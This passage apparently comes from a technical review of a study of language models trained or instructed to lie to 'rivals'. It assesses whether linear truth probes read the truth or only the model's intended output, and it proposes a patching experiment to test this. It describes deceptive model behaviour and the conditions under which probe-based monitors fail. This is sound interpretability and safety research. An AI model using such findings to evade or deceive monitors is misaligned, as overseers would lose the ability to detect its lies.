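Jayabahu next tested whether the models' answers depended on the directions the probes read. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction fitted on both roles made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In the instructed Gemma model, where the answers were easier to change, steering at layer 32 gave these ranges for the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1:

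- 36.5 to 52.4 percent with the direction fitted on both roles
- 16.1 to 92.9 percent with the ally-fitted direction

The better reader of the truth was therefore the weaker lever, which is a result about causal use rather than sensitivity.

It isn't clear that the stronger intervention affects the model's honesty. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, which might push the model towards answering "1", and that would look like honesty when the bit is 1. Tiwari and colleagues observed a similar bias in a model told to answer falsely. When they removed 16 features that both the probe and the model appeared to rely on, 90 of 800 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so removing the features changed its answers without making them more honest.

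Jayabahu could not tell from removing the probe's direction whether the model causally used the bit. The model's behaviour stayed the same, but a newly fitted probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained. Deleting up to eight directions also left the bit readable at better than chance.

The appendices also report activation patching. Jayabahu copied the whole residual-stream activation in the middle layers from a run with an ally into a run with a rival, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. It changed in 99 to 100 percent of trials in a reward-trained Llama model, but in only 50.5 to 61 percent in an instructed one that was also worse at the game. In Gemma and Qwen models matched for behaviour, the difference mostly disappeared, with effects between 0.955 and 1.000 under both kinds of training. An earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), used a similar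 method, copying attention-head activations from runs with an honest prompt into runs with a lying one.

Jayabahu's patches show that the copied activation affects the answer, but not which part of it does, because the whole activation contains information about the bit, the role and the answer. More importantly for sensitivity, the study scored only the answers and doesn't report what a frozen truth probe returned at a later layer after a patch that changed the bit. If the ally and rival runs stated the same bit, a truth probe's reading should have stayed the same, which would make this patch a control rather than a sensitivity test.

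### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a reward-trained model that lies reliably, such as the Gemma one, and two frozen probes, one fitted on allies and one on both roles. The researcher should fix the probes' thresholds before any patching. The target is a rival trial with bit 1, for which the model should answer "0". Each target has three source runs with the same letters: a rival with bit 0, an ally with bit 1, and an ally with bit 0. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of research, points out that the choice of counterfactual input largely defines what the experiment tests. The researcher should therefore fix these pairings in advance too. The source and target prompts also need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

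The researcher patches in the source's activations at every token from the bit onward except the last, where the probes read. A patch at the probe's own site would be guaranteed to succeed, but here the network has to carry the new information to the last token by attention. The patch should go in after the first few layers, because replacing everything that differs before the first layer would amount to rewriting the prompt. It should not go in too late either, because the last token already holds a readable copy of the bit by layer 4, and patching the other tokens at layer 8 would leave that copy in place.

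**Reading site.** The probes read the last token at layer 32, well after the patch and after the ally-fitted probe has begun to fail. They must read exactly the same quantity they were fitted on. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that in the Pythia models, standard software returns the last layer's activations after normalisation, while an intervention edits them before normalisation. Layer 32 avoids this particular mismatch because it isn't the last of the model's 42 layers.

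If the patch succeeds in changing what the model works with, the possible explanations of a probe's readings make different predictions:

| Source | Model's answer | Probe reads the bit the model uses | Probe reads the prescribed answer | Probe reads the leftover copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, bit 0 | changes | changes | changes | stays |
| Ally, bit 1 | changes | stays | changes | stays |
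| Ally, bit 0 | stays | changes | stays | stays |

The ally-fitted probe would probably match the prescribed-answer column at this depth. The main uncertainty about the other probe is whether it reads the bit the model uses or a leftover copy. Either way, its AUROC on ordinary trials would be 1.000, because the copy always matches the prompt in an unpatched run.

The model's answers show whether the patch worked for the first two sources, but not for the third, which should leave the answer unchanged. The researcher should therefore try several layers on separate trials, choose one where the first two sources change the answer as predicted, and use it for all three. There may be no such layer. If changing the role affects the answer but changing the bit doesn't, the model itself may be using the copy at the last token. The researcher would then patch that token in an early layer, with a random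 direction as a baseline for how much of the effect is simple addition.

Several controls would guard against misleading results. One is a source with the same bit and role as the target but with the letters swapped. Patching from it should leave both the bit and the prescribed answer unchanged. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that patching along a "correct answer" direction transferred the correct option's symbol more faithfully than its content, so a probe might well pick up the letter. Two more controls come from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which copied the same activations into random positions and also patched after the model had answered. Its patches to a stated reasoning step stopped having an effect by layer 20 of 36 in the larger model, which is another reason to try several layers. The usual checks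 for off-distribution states also apply, because the last token and the rest of the prompt now come from different runs.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, ran a roughly similar experiment on a vision model, using probes that estimated how far away each part of an image was. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi patched one layer along its probe's direction and measured how far the estimates at later layers moved towards the other image's. The effect was 1 at the patched layer, by construction. After a patch in layer 8, it was 0.76 one layer later and 0.18 four layers later, and after a patch in layer 1, it was 0.12 one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But each layer had its own probe, and if the probes' directions differ, the measured effect would shrink even if the network carried the patched value forward unchanged. Patching other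 tokens and using one probe at one reading site avoids this ambiguity.

If the reading does change, path patching could show whether the new bit reaches the last token directly or through another component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this method as letting a patch affect only one chosen component later in the network.

The version with queues allows a stricter test. Suppose the target run has 74 items in P, 21 in Q and the "fewer than" rule, while the source run has 21 in P, 74 in Q and the "more than" rule. The bit is 0 in both runs. The researcher patches only the activations at the two quantity tokens from the source into the target. The quantities come before the rule in this prompt, so these activations can't contain information about the rule. After the patch, P is the shorter queue under a "fewer than" rule, so the bit should be 1. If the probe reads 1, that value can't have been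 copied from either run, so the network must have combined the new quantities with the old rule. No model in the study lied reliably in this version, so the test would be better evidence about whether the probe follows a computed truth than about deception.

### Verdicts and limits

**Sensitivity.** On the reward-trained Gemma models, the ally-fitted probe fails to read the true bit at the last layer. It predicts the prescribed answer very well, with an AUROC of 0.994, but these models always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so the probe might instead follow what the model is about to output. The probe fitted on both roles passes the input test for bits stated in the prompt if its threshold is well placed. We won't know whether it follows anything the model uses until someone runs the patching test.

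**Safety.** The probe fitted on both roles had about 150 rival test trials per model, or about 75 for each value of the bit. Even 75 correct readings out of 75 would only bound the error rate at about 4 percent. The trials may not be independent, because similar prompts could appear in both the training and test data. The frozen probe's readings are unsafe once the neighbourhood includes bits the model must infer. A monitor would be most useful in those cases, since anyone who can read the prompt can look up a stated bit.

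Fitting a probe on both roles requires labelled examples of the model lying, which an operator who has never caught the model lying may not have. Jayabahu also tested only single-letter answers, and doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains the poor scores of deception probes in other studies. The records are incomplete. For example, exact counts of test trials by role are missing, and it is uncertain which model was steered in two of the steering experiments. Jayabahu released the code and summary results but no trained weights, probes or activations, so anyone who wants to run the missing experiment will first have to train a model to lie.
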